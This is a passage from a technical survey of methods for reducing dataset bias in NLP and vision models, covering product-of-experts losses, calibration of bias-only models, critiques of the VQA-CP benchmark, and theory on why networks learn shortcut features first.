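Every method works on Indicator. On Excluder, reweighting recovers only about two of the eleven points lost to the bias, because nearly all examples get the same weight when the bias only rules out a class. The exceptions, where the token happens to match the correct class, get about twice that weight but make up only 3% of the data. Reweighting can only change how much existing examples count, and too few examples in Excluder contradict the bias.

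The Dependent setting breaks the independence assumption behind the product of experts. The first token indicates the correct class with probability 0.9 when the end token is "0", which is the case in 80% of examples, and is random when the end token is "1". The bias-only model has no access to the end token, so it assigns the indicated class the average probability across both cases, about 0.79, on every example.

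The main model does see the end token, so on examples that end in "1" it fits the training data best by lowering its own probability for the named class, which cancels the bias-only model's useless contribution. If the sentences contained no other information, the best fit would be a uniform distribution divided by (0.79, 0.11, 0.11) and rescaled to sum to 1, which leaves only 6% for that class. In the experiment the sentences do contain information, and the main model gave that class 22.5% on average, where an unbiased model would give 33%.

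A single average correction, which is too strong where the bias is unreliable, is too weak where the bias is reliable. On examples that end in "0", the named class is correct 90% of the time, so dividing by 0.79 removes too little, and the same calculation gives the main model a best fit of 0.55 instead of 0.33.

Learned-mixin is meant for this case, and it worked. Its gate was 0.00 on examples with an unreliable first token and 1.91 on the others, and the main model gave the named class an average of 34.5%. On test data that kept the bias, accuracy was 77.7%, down from 85.0% with the product. That drop is a sign of success, because a model that ignores the tokens can't score much above 78.9% on either test.

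On real data the gate often fell close to zero, which the entropy penalty is meant to prevent. Without the penalty, learned-mixin scored 42.3 F1 on Adversarial SQuAD, no better than the 42.5 of standard training. On the TriviaQA-CP questions about places, the average gate was 0.25 and the score did not improve either. Adding the penalty raised the two scores by 9.6 and 6.6 points. A learned gate can therefore correct for the independence assumption, but it may need a penalty whose strength someone has to choose.

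### When the bias-only model is miscalibrated

A product of experts can fail even when the independence assumption holds, because the main model divides out the bias-only model's errors along with the bias. Xiong and colleagues studied the effect of a miscalibrated bias-only model, for example one where classes assigned a probability of 0.9 are correct only 70% of the time.

Take two equally common classes, A and B. Suppose that for some example the bias feature implies a probability of 0.7 for A, and the intended features imply 0.6. Together they imply

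0.7 × 0.6 / (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4) = 0.78

A calibrated bias-only model outputs 0.7. Dividing each class's probability by its output and rescaling gives the main model's best fit:

(0.78 / 0.7) / (0.78 / 0.7 + 0.22 / 0.3) = 0.60

This is exactly what the intended features imply. An overconfident bias-only model might output 0.9 instead:

(0.78 / 0.9) / (0.78 / 0.9 + 0.22 / 0.1) = 0.28

Now the main model prefers B, although the bias feature and the intended features both favour A.

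An underconfident bias-only model leaves some of the bias in place. Suppose the intended features give A a probability of 0.4, so B is the better answer. With a bias of 0.7 towards A, the data give A about 0.61. Dividing out the 0.7 restores 0.4, but if the bias-only model outputs 0.6 instead, A only falls to 0.51 and the main model still gives the biased answer.

Xiong and colleagues prove two theorems about such errors for the case of two classes. The first applies to a group of examples to which the bias-only model gives the same probability, provided that the true probability implied by the bias feature varies little among them. The calibration error is the gap between the bias-only model's probability and the actual frequency of the class in this group. Once this error passes a threshold, the main model picks the label favoured by the intended features on fewer of these examples as the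 error grows.

The threshold is higher when the intended features nearly determine the label. If they gave A a probability of 0.95 in the example above, the main model would still assign A a probability of 0.83 despite the overconfident output of 0.9. Calibration therefore matters most for tasks with ambiguous examples.

Their second theorem concerns in-distribution accuracy. The main model predicts something other than the most probable label in the training data exactly when the bias-only model assigns that label a higher probability than it has in the data. In the first example, A has probability 0.78 in the data, so a bias-only output of 0.9 for A flips the answer and an output of 0.7 doesn't. Debiasing requires some of these changes, as in the case where B was the better answer, but an overconfident bias-only model causes others that only reduce accuracy.

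The bias-only models in use were miscalibrated. The average gap between predicted probability and actual frequency, computed class by class, was 7.1 percentage points for a claim-only model on FEVER, 9.8 for the word-overlap model on MNLI, and 3.0 for a hypothesis-only model on MNLI.

Xiong and colleagues propose a remedy, MoCaD, which calibrates the trained bias-only model before training the main model. They tried two calibration methods. Temperature scaling divides the bias-only model's logits by one learned number, which changes its confidence but never its predicted class. Dirichlet calibration applies a learned linear transformation to the logarithms of the probabilities, so it can also change the predicted class. The table shows mean accuracy over five runs with BERT.

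| Training | FEVER, ordinary | FEVER, symmetric test | MNLI, ordinary | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 87.1 | 56.5 | 84.2 | 61.2 |
| Product of experts | 84.0 | 62.0 | 82.8 | 68.1 |
| Product with temperature scaling | 82.0 | 63.3 | 83.9 | 69.1 |
| Product with Dirichlet calibration | 87.1 | 65.9 | 84.1 | 70.7 |

Dirichlet calibration gained 3.9 points on the symmetric test and 2.6 on HANS, and restored nearly all the lost in-distribution accuracy. Better calibration may not be the only reason, because this step also made the bias-only models more accurate. The word-overlap model's accuracy rose from 54.8% to 69.9%. Temperature scaling is a cleaner test of the theory, and it gained only 1.3 points on the symmetric test and 1.0 on HANS, where the standard deviation between runs was about 3 points.

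The other results mostly fit the theory. The hypothesis-only model was underconfident, so calibration made it more confident. In-distribution accuracy with the product then fell from 83.2% to 82.7%, as the second theorem predicts. Learned-mixin got worse on HANS, from 65.5% to 62.7% with Dirichlet calibration, but the theory does not cover it because of its gate.

MoCaD's gains were inconsistent on images. Xiong and colleagues used nine classes from ImageNet, a large photo collection, and treated texture as the bias. Their bias-only model was a network restricted to small patches of the image. They tested on ImageNet-A, a challenge set of natural photographs that standard networks misclassify. The product scored 31.8% without calibration, 31.9% with temperature scaling and 30.5% with Dirichlet calibration, and these differences are within the variation between runs. The researchers suggest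 that people disagree less about image classes such as "bird" than about entailment, so the intended features are more decisive and calibration errors do less damage. This explanation agrees with their first theorem, but they didn't test it directly.

### What people have to know

These methods require knowing more than what the bias is. In *Investigating Ensemble Methods for Model Robustness Improvement of Text Classifiers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2022) found that the best size for a bias-only model depends on the bias. For each bias, they trained bias-only models ranging from simple classifiers to a full-size BERT, using only training examples that contain the bias. They then kept the bias-only model that helped the main model do best on examples that contradict the bias.

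One of the biases was that all words of the second sentence occur in the first. On MNLI pairs that have this feature but aren't entailments, standard training reached 28.6%, the product with logistic regression 38.9%, and the product with a very small BERT 45.3%. On FEVER, the best bias model was a full-size BERT when it saw only the claim and a very small BERT when it saw only the evidence. These sizes could not be predicted from a description of the bias, and finding them took a separate set of counterexamples for each bias.

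The better bias-only models also removed more of the useful information. Combining the best ones raised HANS accuracy to 70.6%, from 67.1% with logistic regression, but lowered MNLI accuracy from 83.5% to 81.5%. In the same comparison, confidence regularisation, which keeps the biased examples in training, reached about the same HANS accuracy (70.5%) without the loss on MNLI (84.7%).

Factoring out more biases does not always help. Zhao and colleagues found that adding a bias-only model for negation sometimes lowered accuracy on HANS, which contains no examples of the negation bias. People rarely know which biases will be present when they use a model, and the researchers leave open how to handle conflicts between biases.

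Knowledge of the test set can also inflate results. On Adversarial SQuAD, debiasing with a bias-only model that Clark and colleagues tailored to how the distractor sentences were written gave an F1 score of 51.8, compared with 48.3 for the general version. That knowledge therefore accounted for 3.5 of the 9.3 points gained.

This work covers only biases that someone has already found. *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding* (2023) acknowledges the large gains from hand-built models but argues that identifying every type of bias in a very large dataset is slow and costly.

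### Gains specific to the challenge set

Clark and colleagues' largest gain came on VQA-CP, which has also drawn the most criticism. VQA-CP divides the questions of an existing dataset, VQA v2, into new training and test sets. Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, showed that for each type of question, the usual answers in the two sets are roughly inverses. If "yes" is the usual answer to a type of question in training, "no" is usually correct in the test.

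A method can exploit this without looking at the image. Teney and colleagues wrote a program that identifies the question type from the first words and guesses an answer at random, favouring answers that were rarer in training. It beat all the published methods in their comparison on yes/no and number questions.

| Accuracy on the VQA-CP test | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 43.0 | 12.2 | 44.0 |
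| Learned-mixin+H | 72.6 | 31.1 | 47.0 |
| Random guesses, inverted | 83.3 | 49.3 | 0.0 |

Learned-mixin+H gained 30 points on yes/no questions and 19 on number questions, but only 3 on other questions, which guessing can't solve. Its mechanism may explain part of this pattern. With a gate of 1, dividing by the bias-only model's output should leave the main model neutral between common and rare answers. A larger gate overcorrects, so the main model favours answers that were rare in training. The entropy penalty increases the gate, and favouring those rare answers raises the score on VQA-CP.

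The usual check on in-distribution accuracy, which is to retrain the model on VQA v2 and test it there, doesn't reveal the problem. VQA v2 pairs each question with two images that have different answers, so opposite answers are about equally common and there is little imbalance to invert.

Teney and colleagues demonstrated this with a simple method of their own. They trained the model on each question with both its own image and a random one, and penalised it for giving the correct answer with the random image. At one setting, the method reached 55.4% on the VQA-CP test, more than learned-mixin+H. On 8,000 questions held out from the VQA-CP training data, accuracy fell from 64.7% to 54.2%. With the usual retraining on VQA v2, the drop looked much smaller, from 59.9% to 57.2%.

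They recommend testing the same trained model on both kinds of data and judging methods only by the "other" questions. On those questions, their method gained 2.0 points on the test and lost 2.3 on held-out training data. So robustness on this benchmark can really improve, but by far less than the headline scores suggest.

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, reached a similar conclusion about another family of methods, which train a model to rely on the image regions that people marked as relevant. The two they tested raised VQA-CP accuracy from 40.1% to 48.2% and 49.1%. When the researchers replaced the marked regions with random ones, the scores were almost identical.

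They then dropped the regions and added a loss that pushes the scores of all answers, right or wrong, towards zero on a fixed 1% of the training examples. This reached 48.9%, about the same as learned-mixin's 48.7% in Clark and colleagues' experiments. A model can therefore gain nine points on VQA-CP just by fitting the training answers less closely, so such a gain is not evidence that it uses the image better.

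A hand-built model of the question also misses biases that involve the image. *Beyond Question-Based Biases* (Dancette, Cadène and colleagues, 2021) looked for these by searching the VQA v2 training set for simple rules that predict an answer from words in the question and objects in the image. One rule predicts "tennis" when the question contains "what" and "sport" and the image contains a racket. It was right on 98% of the 667 training examples it matched, but it fails when someone asks which sport people could play on the field in the background.

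The search found about 1.12 million rules. About 50,000 used only words, 77,000 used only objects, and about 90% combined the two. Dancette and colleagues then built a new challenge set from validation questions on which the rules give wrong answers. Most existing methods for reducing bias lowered average accuracy without improving much on these counterexamples.

Another test set, GQA-OOD, contains questions with rare answers, such as roses that aren't red. *Roses Are Red, Violets Are Blue... but Should Vqa Expect Them To?* (2020), which introduced it, combined a standard question-answering model with several bias-reduction techniques. According to the survey *Visual Question Answering* (2023), none of the techniques improved accuracy on the rare answers. GQA-OOD keeps the original training data, so these models could not exploit an artificial reversal of the usual answers.

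### Are the biased examples wasted?

The losses all assume that if a bias-only model can classify an example correctly, the main model will use the same shortcut on it. Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021), in *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances*, tested this on MNLI and FEVER. They trained one BERT on the full input and another on only the hypothesis or claim, and selected the validation examples that both classified correctly. They then removed one word or word piece at a time and recorded how much each removal changed the score of the correct class. If these changes differed enough between the two models, they counted the models as using different evidence.

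Two annotators judged 250 examples for each of the four combinations of two datasets and two kinds of auxiliary model to set the cut-off. The hypothesis-only model and the main model both classified 5,381 MNLI examples correctly, but they relied on different words in 1,723 of them, or 32%. The share was also about a third for the claim-only model on FEVER. In one MNLI example, the hypothesis-only model predicted contradiction mainly from the word "never", while the main model also used "worked" in the first sentence and "never worked" in the second.

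The researchers conclude that giving all such examples less weight wastes training data, and that the waste differs by class. On FEVER, the models differed most often on claims that the evidence supports, so the researchers suggest reducing the weight of those examples by less.

This conclusion goes somewhat beyond the experiment. The main model may use different evidence without using better evidence, and Amirkhani and Pilehvar acknowledge that it may be relying on another bias. They also studied a main model trained in the standard way, so their results don't show what it would have learned from the same examples under a debiasing loss.

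In a follow-up, *Guide the Learner* (Modarressi, Amirkhani and Pilehvar, 2023), the same two researchers and a colleague did change the training. They compare which words the two models rely on for each training example. If the words are similar, the main model trains mostly with the product of experts. If they differ, it trains mostly with ordinary cross-entropy, so the example keeps its full influence.

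On FEVER with a claim-only model, this gave 67.0% on the symmetric test, compared with 65.2% for a fixed mixture of the two losses, which ignores the similarity. On ordinary FEVER examples the fixed mixture did better, with 86.1% against 85.5%. These are averages over six runs. The 1.8-point gain on the symmetric test is smaller than the standard deviations there, 2.0 and 2.3 points, so the benefit of keeping the right examples is plausible but unproven.

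Modarressi and colleagues also reran earlier methods from their published code and got results that differed significantly from those reported. In their runs, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' jointly trained product of experts reached 63.6% on HANS (standard deviation 1.9 points), against 62.9% (2.7 points) for standard training. The gain was much larger on FEVER's symmetric test, where the same method reached 64.3% against 56.5%.

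## Why would a weak or briefly trained model learn the bias first?

A hand-built model can only factor out a bias that someone has found and described. Weak-learner methods instead assume that networks learn the bias feature more easily than the intended feature. A model that is small, sees few examples or stops training early should then learn the bias and not much else. Most of the training examples it gets wrong would be bias-conflicting, and the main model could learn from them without anyone identifying the bias.

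Debiasing with a weak or early-stopped model requires a model size or stopping time at which the network has learned the bias feature but has hardly begun to learn the intended one. Learning the bias feature only slightly sooner isn't enough.

### Malignant and benign bias

In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) tested the assumption by swapping the task and the bias. They trained one network to recognise the digit and another to recognise the colour on Colored MNIST, where digit and colour matched in 99% of the training images. They then tested both networks on images in which digit and colour were unrelated. They did the same with Corrupted CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of objects, each degraded by one type of corruption.

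| Task | Bias feature | Accuracy after biased training | Accuracy after unbiased training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | Colour | 50.3 | 96.4 |
| Colour | Digit | 99.97 | 100.0 |
| Object | Corruption | 22.7 | 80.0 |
| Corruption | Object | 98.3 | 99.6 |

The correlation between digit and colour is the same in both directions, but it harmed only the network learning digits. Nam and colleagues call a bias malignant if a model trained on biased data is less accurate on unbiased test data than a model trained on unbiased data, and benign if it isn't. They argue that a bias is malignant when its feature is easier to learn than the target.

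This explanation is close to circular on its own, because the only evidence that colour is easier to learn is the drop in accuracy that the explanation is supposed to account for. The loss during training is better evidence. Under a malignant bias, the loss on bias-aligned examples quickly fell towards zero, while the loss on bias-conflicting examples rose at first and started to fall only once the aligned loss was near zero. Under a benign bias, the two loss curves were almost indistinguishable.

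The initial rise in the loss on oddly coloured images is a sign that the network has learned the bias. An untrained network with ten classes gives the correct digit a probability of about 0.1, for a loss of 2.3. If it then learns to predict the digit from the colour, it may give the correct digit of an oddly coloured image a probability of only 0.01, and the loss rises to 4.6.

### Learning curves and errors on other data

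Utama and colleagues trained BERT on MNLI with a planted cue and tracked its accuracy. The cue was a number added to the second sentence in 30% of the examples. It matched the label in 60% to 90% of those examples, depending on the version of the dataset. Within 10,000 training steps, accuracy reached 100% on test sentences with matching numbers and fell to almost 0% on the same sentences with wrong numbers. The pattern was clearer when the cue was more reliable.

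A single number is about as easy a cue as anyone could design, so this experiment provides little evidence about natural biases. Sanh and colleagues studied those through the mistakes of TinyBERT, a language model with 4 million parameters that reached 67% on MNLI, compared with 84% for the 110-million-parameter BERT. They sorted by hand 1,000 training examples that TinyBERT had misclassified with high confidence.

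TinyBERT wrongly predicted entailment for 51% of these 1,000 examples and contradiction for 46%. Most of the entailment errors were on pairs that shared at least five words (43% of all the examples), and almost all of the contradiction errors were on pairs with a negation in the second sentence (also 43%). On HANS, TinyBERT was right on 99.8% of the pairs where the second sentence follows from the first but only 0.4% of the others, so it treated word overlap as near-certain evidence of entailment.

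Researchers had already built models by hand for these same two biases. The match is encouraging, but Sanh and colleagues were looking for biases they knew from the literature. They also noticed that words such as "dull" and "boring" often led to predictions of contradiction, and they don't rule out further biases. Five shared words is a loose criterion when the sentences are long, and the overlap figure would be more informative if compared with the share of such pairs in the whole training set.

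For images, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) measured the order of learning more directly in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*. They trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and, every few epochs, tested it on landbirds on land in three forms: the full image, the bird alone and the background alone. The network's scores for the background alone levelled off much sooner than its scores for the bird alone.

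### A model with two weights

A very small model can reproduce this order. Suppose the label y is +1 or −1 and the intended feature always equals y. The bias feature equals B·y on a share ρ of the examples and −B·y on the rest, where B is its strength relative to the intended feature. The model scores each example with a weighted sum of the two features and learns the weights by gradient descent on the logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy.

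Both weights start at zero, so every example has the same influence on the first update. That update changes each weight in proportion to the average of feature times label, which is 1 for the intended feature and B(2ρ − 1) for the bias feature. To get the score, the model multiplies the bias weight by B again. After one update, the contributions to the score therefore have the ratio

intended : bias = 1 : B²(2ρ − 1)

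and the bias dominates if B²(2ρ − 1) > 1. A feature that is right less often can win if it is strong enough.

*Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2023) proves the corresponding result for wide two-layer networks, which behave almost like linear models at the start of training. The bias feature's contribution grows with the product of its squared magnitude and its correlation with the label. Fazla and Hashemi derive a condition of the same form, also by approximating the network as a linear model.

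The table follows the two-weight model for B = 2, ρ = 0.95 and a learning rate of 1. The two weights' contributions add up on bias-aligned examples and offset each other on bias-conflicting ones.

| Updates | Contribution of intended feature | Contribution of bias feature | Loss on aligned examples | Loss on conflicting examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.80 | 0.10 | 1.54 |
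| 2 | 0.63 | 1.99 | 0.07 | 1.59 |
| 10 | 1.28 | 2.14 | 0.03 | 1.22 |
| 22 | 1.94 | 1.89 | 0.02 | 0.67 |

The loss on the conflicting examples rises and then falls, as in Nam and colleagues' experiment. From the first update until about the 21st, the model misclassifies exactly the conflicting examples, which is what a weak-learner method requires. From about the 22nd update, the intended feature determines the model's predictions, so a model stopped after then would reveal nothing about the bias.

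The slow start is one cause of the delay. Another is that after the first update, the aligned examples, which are 95% of the data, already have a low loss and so have little influence on either weight. The size of the gradient on the intended weight falls from 0.50 to 0.13, whereas without the bias feature it would fall only to 0.38.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation in a study of how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) formally defines one feature as starving another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. The paper proves that this happens under cross-entropy loss when two features differ in strength and the training examples couple them, again for networks that are close to linear.

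*Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) calculates how much the bias slows learning of the intended feature. Once part of a network makes the best possible prediction from the bias feature alone, the gradient for the intended feature is 4ρ(1 − ρ) times what it would be without the bias, where ρ is the fraction of aligned examples. That is 19% of its normal size when 95% of the examples are aligned, and 4% when 99% are.

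### Whether the intended feature catches up

The two-weight model always learns the intended feature eventually, because it has no other way to fit the conflicting examples. Larger models can memorise those examples instead. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) added 298 inputs of random noise to a linear model with the same two features. They set B to 10 and trained on 1,000 examples, 90% of them aligned. After 50,000 epochs the model classified every training example correctly. Its accuracy was below 40% on test data in which only 10% of examples were aligned, although the intended feature alone would have given 100%.

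Their explanation is that gradient descent tends towards the smallest weights that separate the training examples by a given margin. With B = 10, a weight of 0.1 on the bias feature has the same effect as a weight of 1 on the intended feature. A small weight on the bias is therefore enough to separate the aligned examples, and small weights on the noise inputs separate the hundred or so conflicting ones. So a model can go on relying on the bias however long it trains. This is also the reason to stop early in weak-learner methods, since a fully trained model of this kind makes no training errors that could identify the conflicting examples.

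Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, found an even more extreme preference in nonlinear networks. They placed an image of a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or truck, always pairing 0 with a car and 1 with a truck. Four standard image networks learned to use only the digit. Swapping the photographs at random had no effect on their predictions, although one of the networks could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

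In another of their experiments, the simple feature allowed at most 95% accuracy, while each of the more complex features allowed 100%. The networks still used only the simple feature and scored about 95%. When the researchers removed it, the same networks reached 100%. The preference for the simple feature therefore isn't just a response to how well it predicts the label.

In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) prove a similar result without approximating the network as linear. Their inputs are lists of d values, each +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two values differ, so neither value predicts the label on its own. The third value is the bias feature, and it usually equals the label. Without the bias, a two-layer network can learn the task from a number of examples roughly proportional to d. If the bias is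 strong enough, a network trained on the same amount of data is nearly 100% accurate on aligned inputs and nearly 0% accurate on conflicting ones.

Both features grow exponentially at first, but the bias feature has a large head start. Its growth makes the network confident on the aligned examples, which suppresses the gradient for the intended feature.

The proof covers only biases so strong that the share of conflicting examples shrinks towards zero as d grows. In simulations with a larger share, some neurons learned the intended feature later, and it overtook the bias. For a simplified single neuron, LaBonte and Muthukumar give a formula for how fast the intended feature grows once the bias has settled. The rate is about 0.40 when 10% of the examples are conflicting and 0.09 when 1% are, so a weak learner spends longer having learned only the bias when the bias is stronger.

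### What makes a feature easy

"Easy" has no agreed definition, and Vandenhirtz, Manduchi and colleagues (2023) say in *Signal Is Harder to Learn than Bias* that the field would profit from one. Shah and colleagues define simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs. A feature that separates the classes with one straight cut is simpler than one whose values alternate between the classes in seven bands. Yang and colleagues treat a feature as easier if it varies less between examples relative to its magnitude. If this ratio of variation to magnitude is ten times smaller for the bias feature than for the intended one, the intended feature can contribute only about 0.14 to the score of a typical aligned example early in training, on a scale where the label is 1.

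*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) separates predictivity, how well a feature predicts the label, from availability, how readily a network can extract it from the input. A network can rely on a more available feature over a more predictive one, as in Shah and colleagues' 95% experiment. But the two properties aren't independent in practice. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut's measured availability rose with its correlation with the true label.

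How often the bias feature occurs also matters. If it occurs in a fraction q of the examples and is zero in the rest, the condition in the two-weight model becomes B²q(2ρ − 1) > 1. For a cue that occurs in 30% of the examples and is right in 90% of those, B must exceed about 2.04. If the cue is right in only 60% of them, B must exceed about 4.1. These numbers don't carry over exactly to Utama and colleagues' experiment, because MNLI has three classes, but they suggest why a rare cue has to be very conspicuous for a network to learn it early. A subtle bias that affects few examples may not show up in a weak learner's errors at all.

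The training procedure also affects how much a model relies on the bias. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, found that a network trained on two-class Colored MNIST learned colour quickly and the digit later. Adding random noise to the images increased its reliance on colour, while training with smaller batches reduced it. They also argue theoretically that computing each update from the full dataset favours the shortcut, while small batches favour the intended feature. The argument assumes that separate parts of the network have already specialised in the two features, so it explains which feature training strengthens but not how the specialisation arises. If the effect of batch size is general, two weak learners with the same architecture and training time could differ in bias because of their batch size, which people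 usually choose for speed.

### Small size and short training

Most of the theory is about the order in which a model learns features during training, and it doesn't immediately follow that a small model behaves like a large one stopped early. Qiu and colleagues suggest why it might. In their analysis, neurons that have learned the bias feature stop responding to the intended feature, so a small network may have too few neurons left to learn the intended feature at all.

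*Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (2023) supports this with synthetic data. Larger models relied less on the bias feature when task difficulty was fixed, and a model of fixed size relied on it more as the task got harder. But on Waterbirds, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues saw no clear drop in worst-group error as they enlarged the network under standard training.

The two kinds of weak learner also differ in confidence. When Utama and colleagues trained BERT for one epoch on 5,000 examples, it gave most of its predictions a probability of around 0.4, barely above the 0.33 expected from guessing among three classes. Training for three epochs on only 2,000 examples gave a much more confident model. This difference affects methods that use the weak learner's probabilities, since a product of experts is almost the same as standard training when the weak learner's predictions are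 nearly uniform.

The evidence that small and briefly trained models learn the same biases is indirect. Utama and colleagues plotted learning curves for a number planted in the data as an artificial bias, while Sanh and colleagues sorted a small model's errors on natural sentences. Both results fit the assumption, but they don't show that a large model stopped early would make the same errors on natural sentences as a small one.

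### When the intended feature is not harder

If the intended feature is simpler than the bias, the bias is benign and standard training needs no correction. A weak learner would then learn the intended feature first. The examples it got wrong would be difficult for some other reason, such as unclear images or wrong labels, and giving them more weight could do harm.

Real datasets can contain both kinds of bias. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* describes two shortcuts in Waterbirds, one that a network learned faster than the true label and one that it learned more slowly. The paper's availability measure could not detect the slower one.

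Features of similar difficulty are a greater problem, because a bias that is about as hard to learn as the intended feature can still do damage. Qiu and colleagues studied this using lists of +1 and −1 values, which let them set the complexity of each feature separately. In one version, each feature was a parity, the product of several values. A network gains almost nothing from using only some of the values in a parity, and each added value makes the parity much harder to learn. When the bias feature used 4 values and the intended feature used 10, the network learned the bias completely before it made any progress on the intended feature.

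In the other version, both features were staircases, built from the sum x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ and so on. A network learns the short products first and uses them to find the longer ones. The first steps of the two features were therefore equally easy, and the network learned both features at the same time, even though the intended feature had 14 steps and the bias only 7. Qiu and colleagues argue that staircases resemble real tasks more, because their learning curves look more like those on real data.

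The bias still slowed the learning of the intended feature when the two were almost equally complex. A bias can thus be malignant without being clearly easier to learn, contrary to Nam and colleagues' explanation. In the staircase data, the examples that an early-stopped model singled out overlapped poorly with the true bias-conflicting examples. The number of examples in both sets divided by the number in at least one never reached 0.5.

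According to Qiu and colleagues, this problem does not show up on the usual benchmarks because the biases in them are far simpler than the intended features. Digit colour in Colored MNIST and the background in Waterbirds are closer to the parity case. Success on these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that the assumption holds for a bias nobody has identified.

Even on Colored MNIST, the benefit of assuming that the bias is learned first depends on how many training images conflict with it. When Vandenhirtz and colleagues made 20% of the training images bias-conflicting, standard training reached 94.9% on unbiased test images and beat all three debiasing methods they tried, including their own. They conclude that colour was probably no longer easier to learn than the digit. But the network may still have learned colour first and then had enough counterexamples to correct itself. Final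 accuracy can't distinguish these explanations, but separate loss curves for aligned and conflicting images could.

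## Can a small or data-starved model replace the hand-built one?

In 2020 three research groups replaced the hand-built bias-only model for language tasks with a general-purpose auxiliary model that could not learn the whole task. The main model still trains against the auxiliary model's predictions, usually in a product of experts, but researchers don't have to specify biases such as word overlap or negation. Sanh and colleagues used a small model, and Utama and colleagues used a full-size model with very little training data. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020), in *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*, trained a smaller and a larger model together.

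### A small model trained on all the data

Sanh and colleagues first trained TinyBERT on the full MNLI training set with ordinary cross-entropy. They then froze TinyBERT, trained BERT in a product of experts with it, and kept only BERT. The table shows mean accuracy over six runs. "MNLI hard" contains the test examples that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong.

| Model | MNLI | HANS, entailment | HANS, non-entailment | MNLI hard |
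|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, standard training | 84.5 | 98.1 | 26.7 | 77.0 |
| TinyBERT | 66.9 | 99.8 | 0.4 | 46.7 |
| BERT, product | 81.4 | 81.1 | 56.4 | 76.5 |
| BERT, product plus cross-entropy | 83.3 | 94.5 | 41.4 | 77.6 |

The product more than doubled accuracy on the HANS pairs where the second sentence does not follow from the first. Accuracy fell by 17 points on the pairs where it does follow, and by 3 points on MNLI. The hand-built word-overlap model from 2019 had shifted BERT's HANS results further in the same direction, but it lowered MNLI accuracy by only about one point. Using TinyBERT probably lowers MNLI accuracy more because TinyBERT has learned part of the task along with the biases, and the product removes both.

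The improvement was also uneven. In some HANS pairs, the second sentence is a run of consecutive words from the first, such as "The pilot laughed" from "The nurse near the pilot laughed". On the non-entailment pairs of this type, accuracy rose from 10.0% to 35.7%, so the debiased model still labeled nearly two thirds of them as entailment.

To recover some of the lost accuracy, Sanh and colleagues added ordinary cross-entropy with a weight of 0.3:

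loss = −log e_y − 0.3 · log p_y

where e_y and p_y are the probabilities that the ensemble and the main model give to the correct label. This restored 2.0 of the 3.2 points lost on MNLI but gave up half of the gain on the non-entailment pairs. The HANS average hides most of this exchange, since it only falls from 68.8% to 67.9%.

Accuracy on MNLI's hard subset barely changed, even though TinyBERT's confident errors had pointed to negation as well as word overlap, which gave reason to expect a gain. The gap between ordinary MNLI and the hard subset shrank from 7.6 to 4.8 points under the product, but only because accuracy on ordinary MNLI fell.

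Results on the other tasks were weaker. On ordinary SQuAD questions the product lowered F1 from 88.7 to 83.1, and it raised the score on Adversarial SQuAD only from 54.0 to 54.9. With added cross-entropy both figures were better, at 86.5 and 56.8. Sanh and colleagues suggest that TinyBERT had picked up useful information on this task, so that removing all of it went too far. On FEVER's symmetric test the product gained 4.8 points, from 55.1% to 60.0%, and lost 3.6 points on ordinary examples. (The symmetric test has two versions. According to *DBR*, BERT scores 55.1% on the first and 63.1% on the second, so results on different versions aren't comparable.)

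The method also needs enough bias-conflicting examples. In another experiment, the researchers added a label-revealing prefix to 20,000 MNLI examples and varied how often it was right. The product held up better than standard training once the prefix was right in at least 60% of examples. As that share neared 100%, the product's accuracy also dropped, because TinyBERT made very few mistakes for BERT to learn from.

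### A copy with almost no data

Utama and colleagues used a copy of BERT as the auxiliary model and restricted its training data. For MNLI, they trained the copy for three epochs on 2,000 random examples, about 0.5% of the training set. For FEVER and QQP, they used 500 examples. They chose these numbers without looking at the challenge sets.

The copy then predicted labels for the rest of the training set. Its probabilities replaced the bias-only model's in reweighting, the product of experts or confidence regularisation. The copy had not trained on these examples, so it could not have memorised the bias-conflicting ones.

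Such a small sample might miss a bias. To check, Utama and colleagues trained ten copies on different samples and compared them with two simple hand-built models. One copy failed to train and guessed at random, which is easy to notice and fix by drawing another sample. The others scored 79% to 85% on MNLI validation examples that a word-overlap model classified correctly, and 56% to 59% on the rest. When the examples were split by whether a hypothesis-only model classified them correctly, the ranges were 72% to 77% and 48% to 50%. These copies therefore picked up both known biases consistently. They also learned more than that, since a model that used only the hypothesis in the same way would have scored close to zero on the examples the hypothesis-only model got wrong.

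An auxiliary model that captures several biases reduces the influence of more examples than a hand-built model does, so the main model has less to learn from. Utama and colleagues introduced annealing for this reason. It raises the auxiliary probabilities to a power that shrinks during training, in their case from 1 to 0.8. Suppose the auxiliary model gives the correct label a probability of 0.98 and the two others 0.01 each. Under reweighting, the example's weight starts at 0.02 and ends at 0.05. With a final exponent of 0, it would end at 0.67, like every other example.

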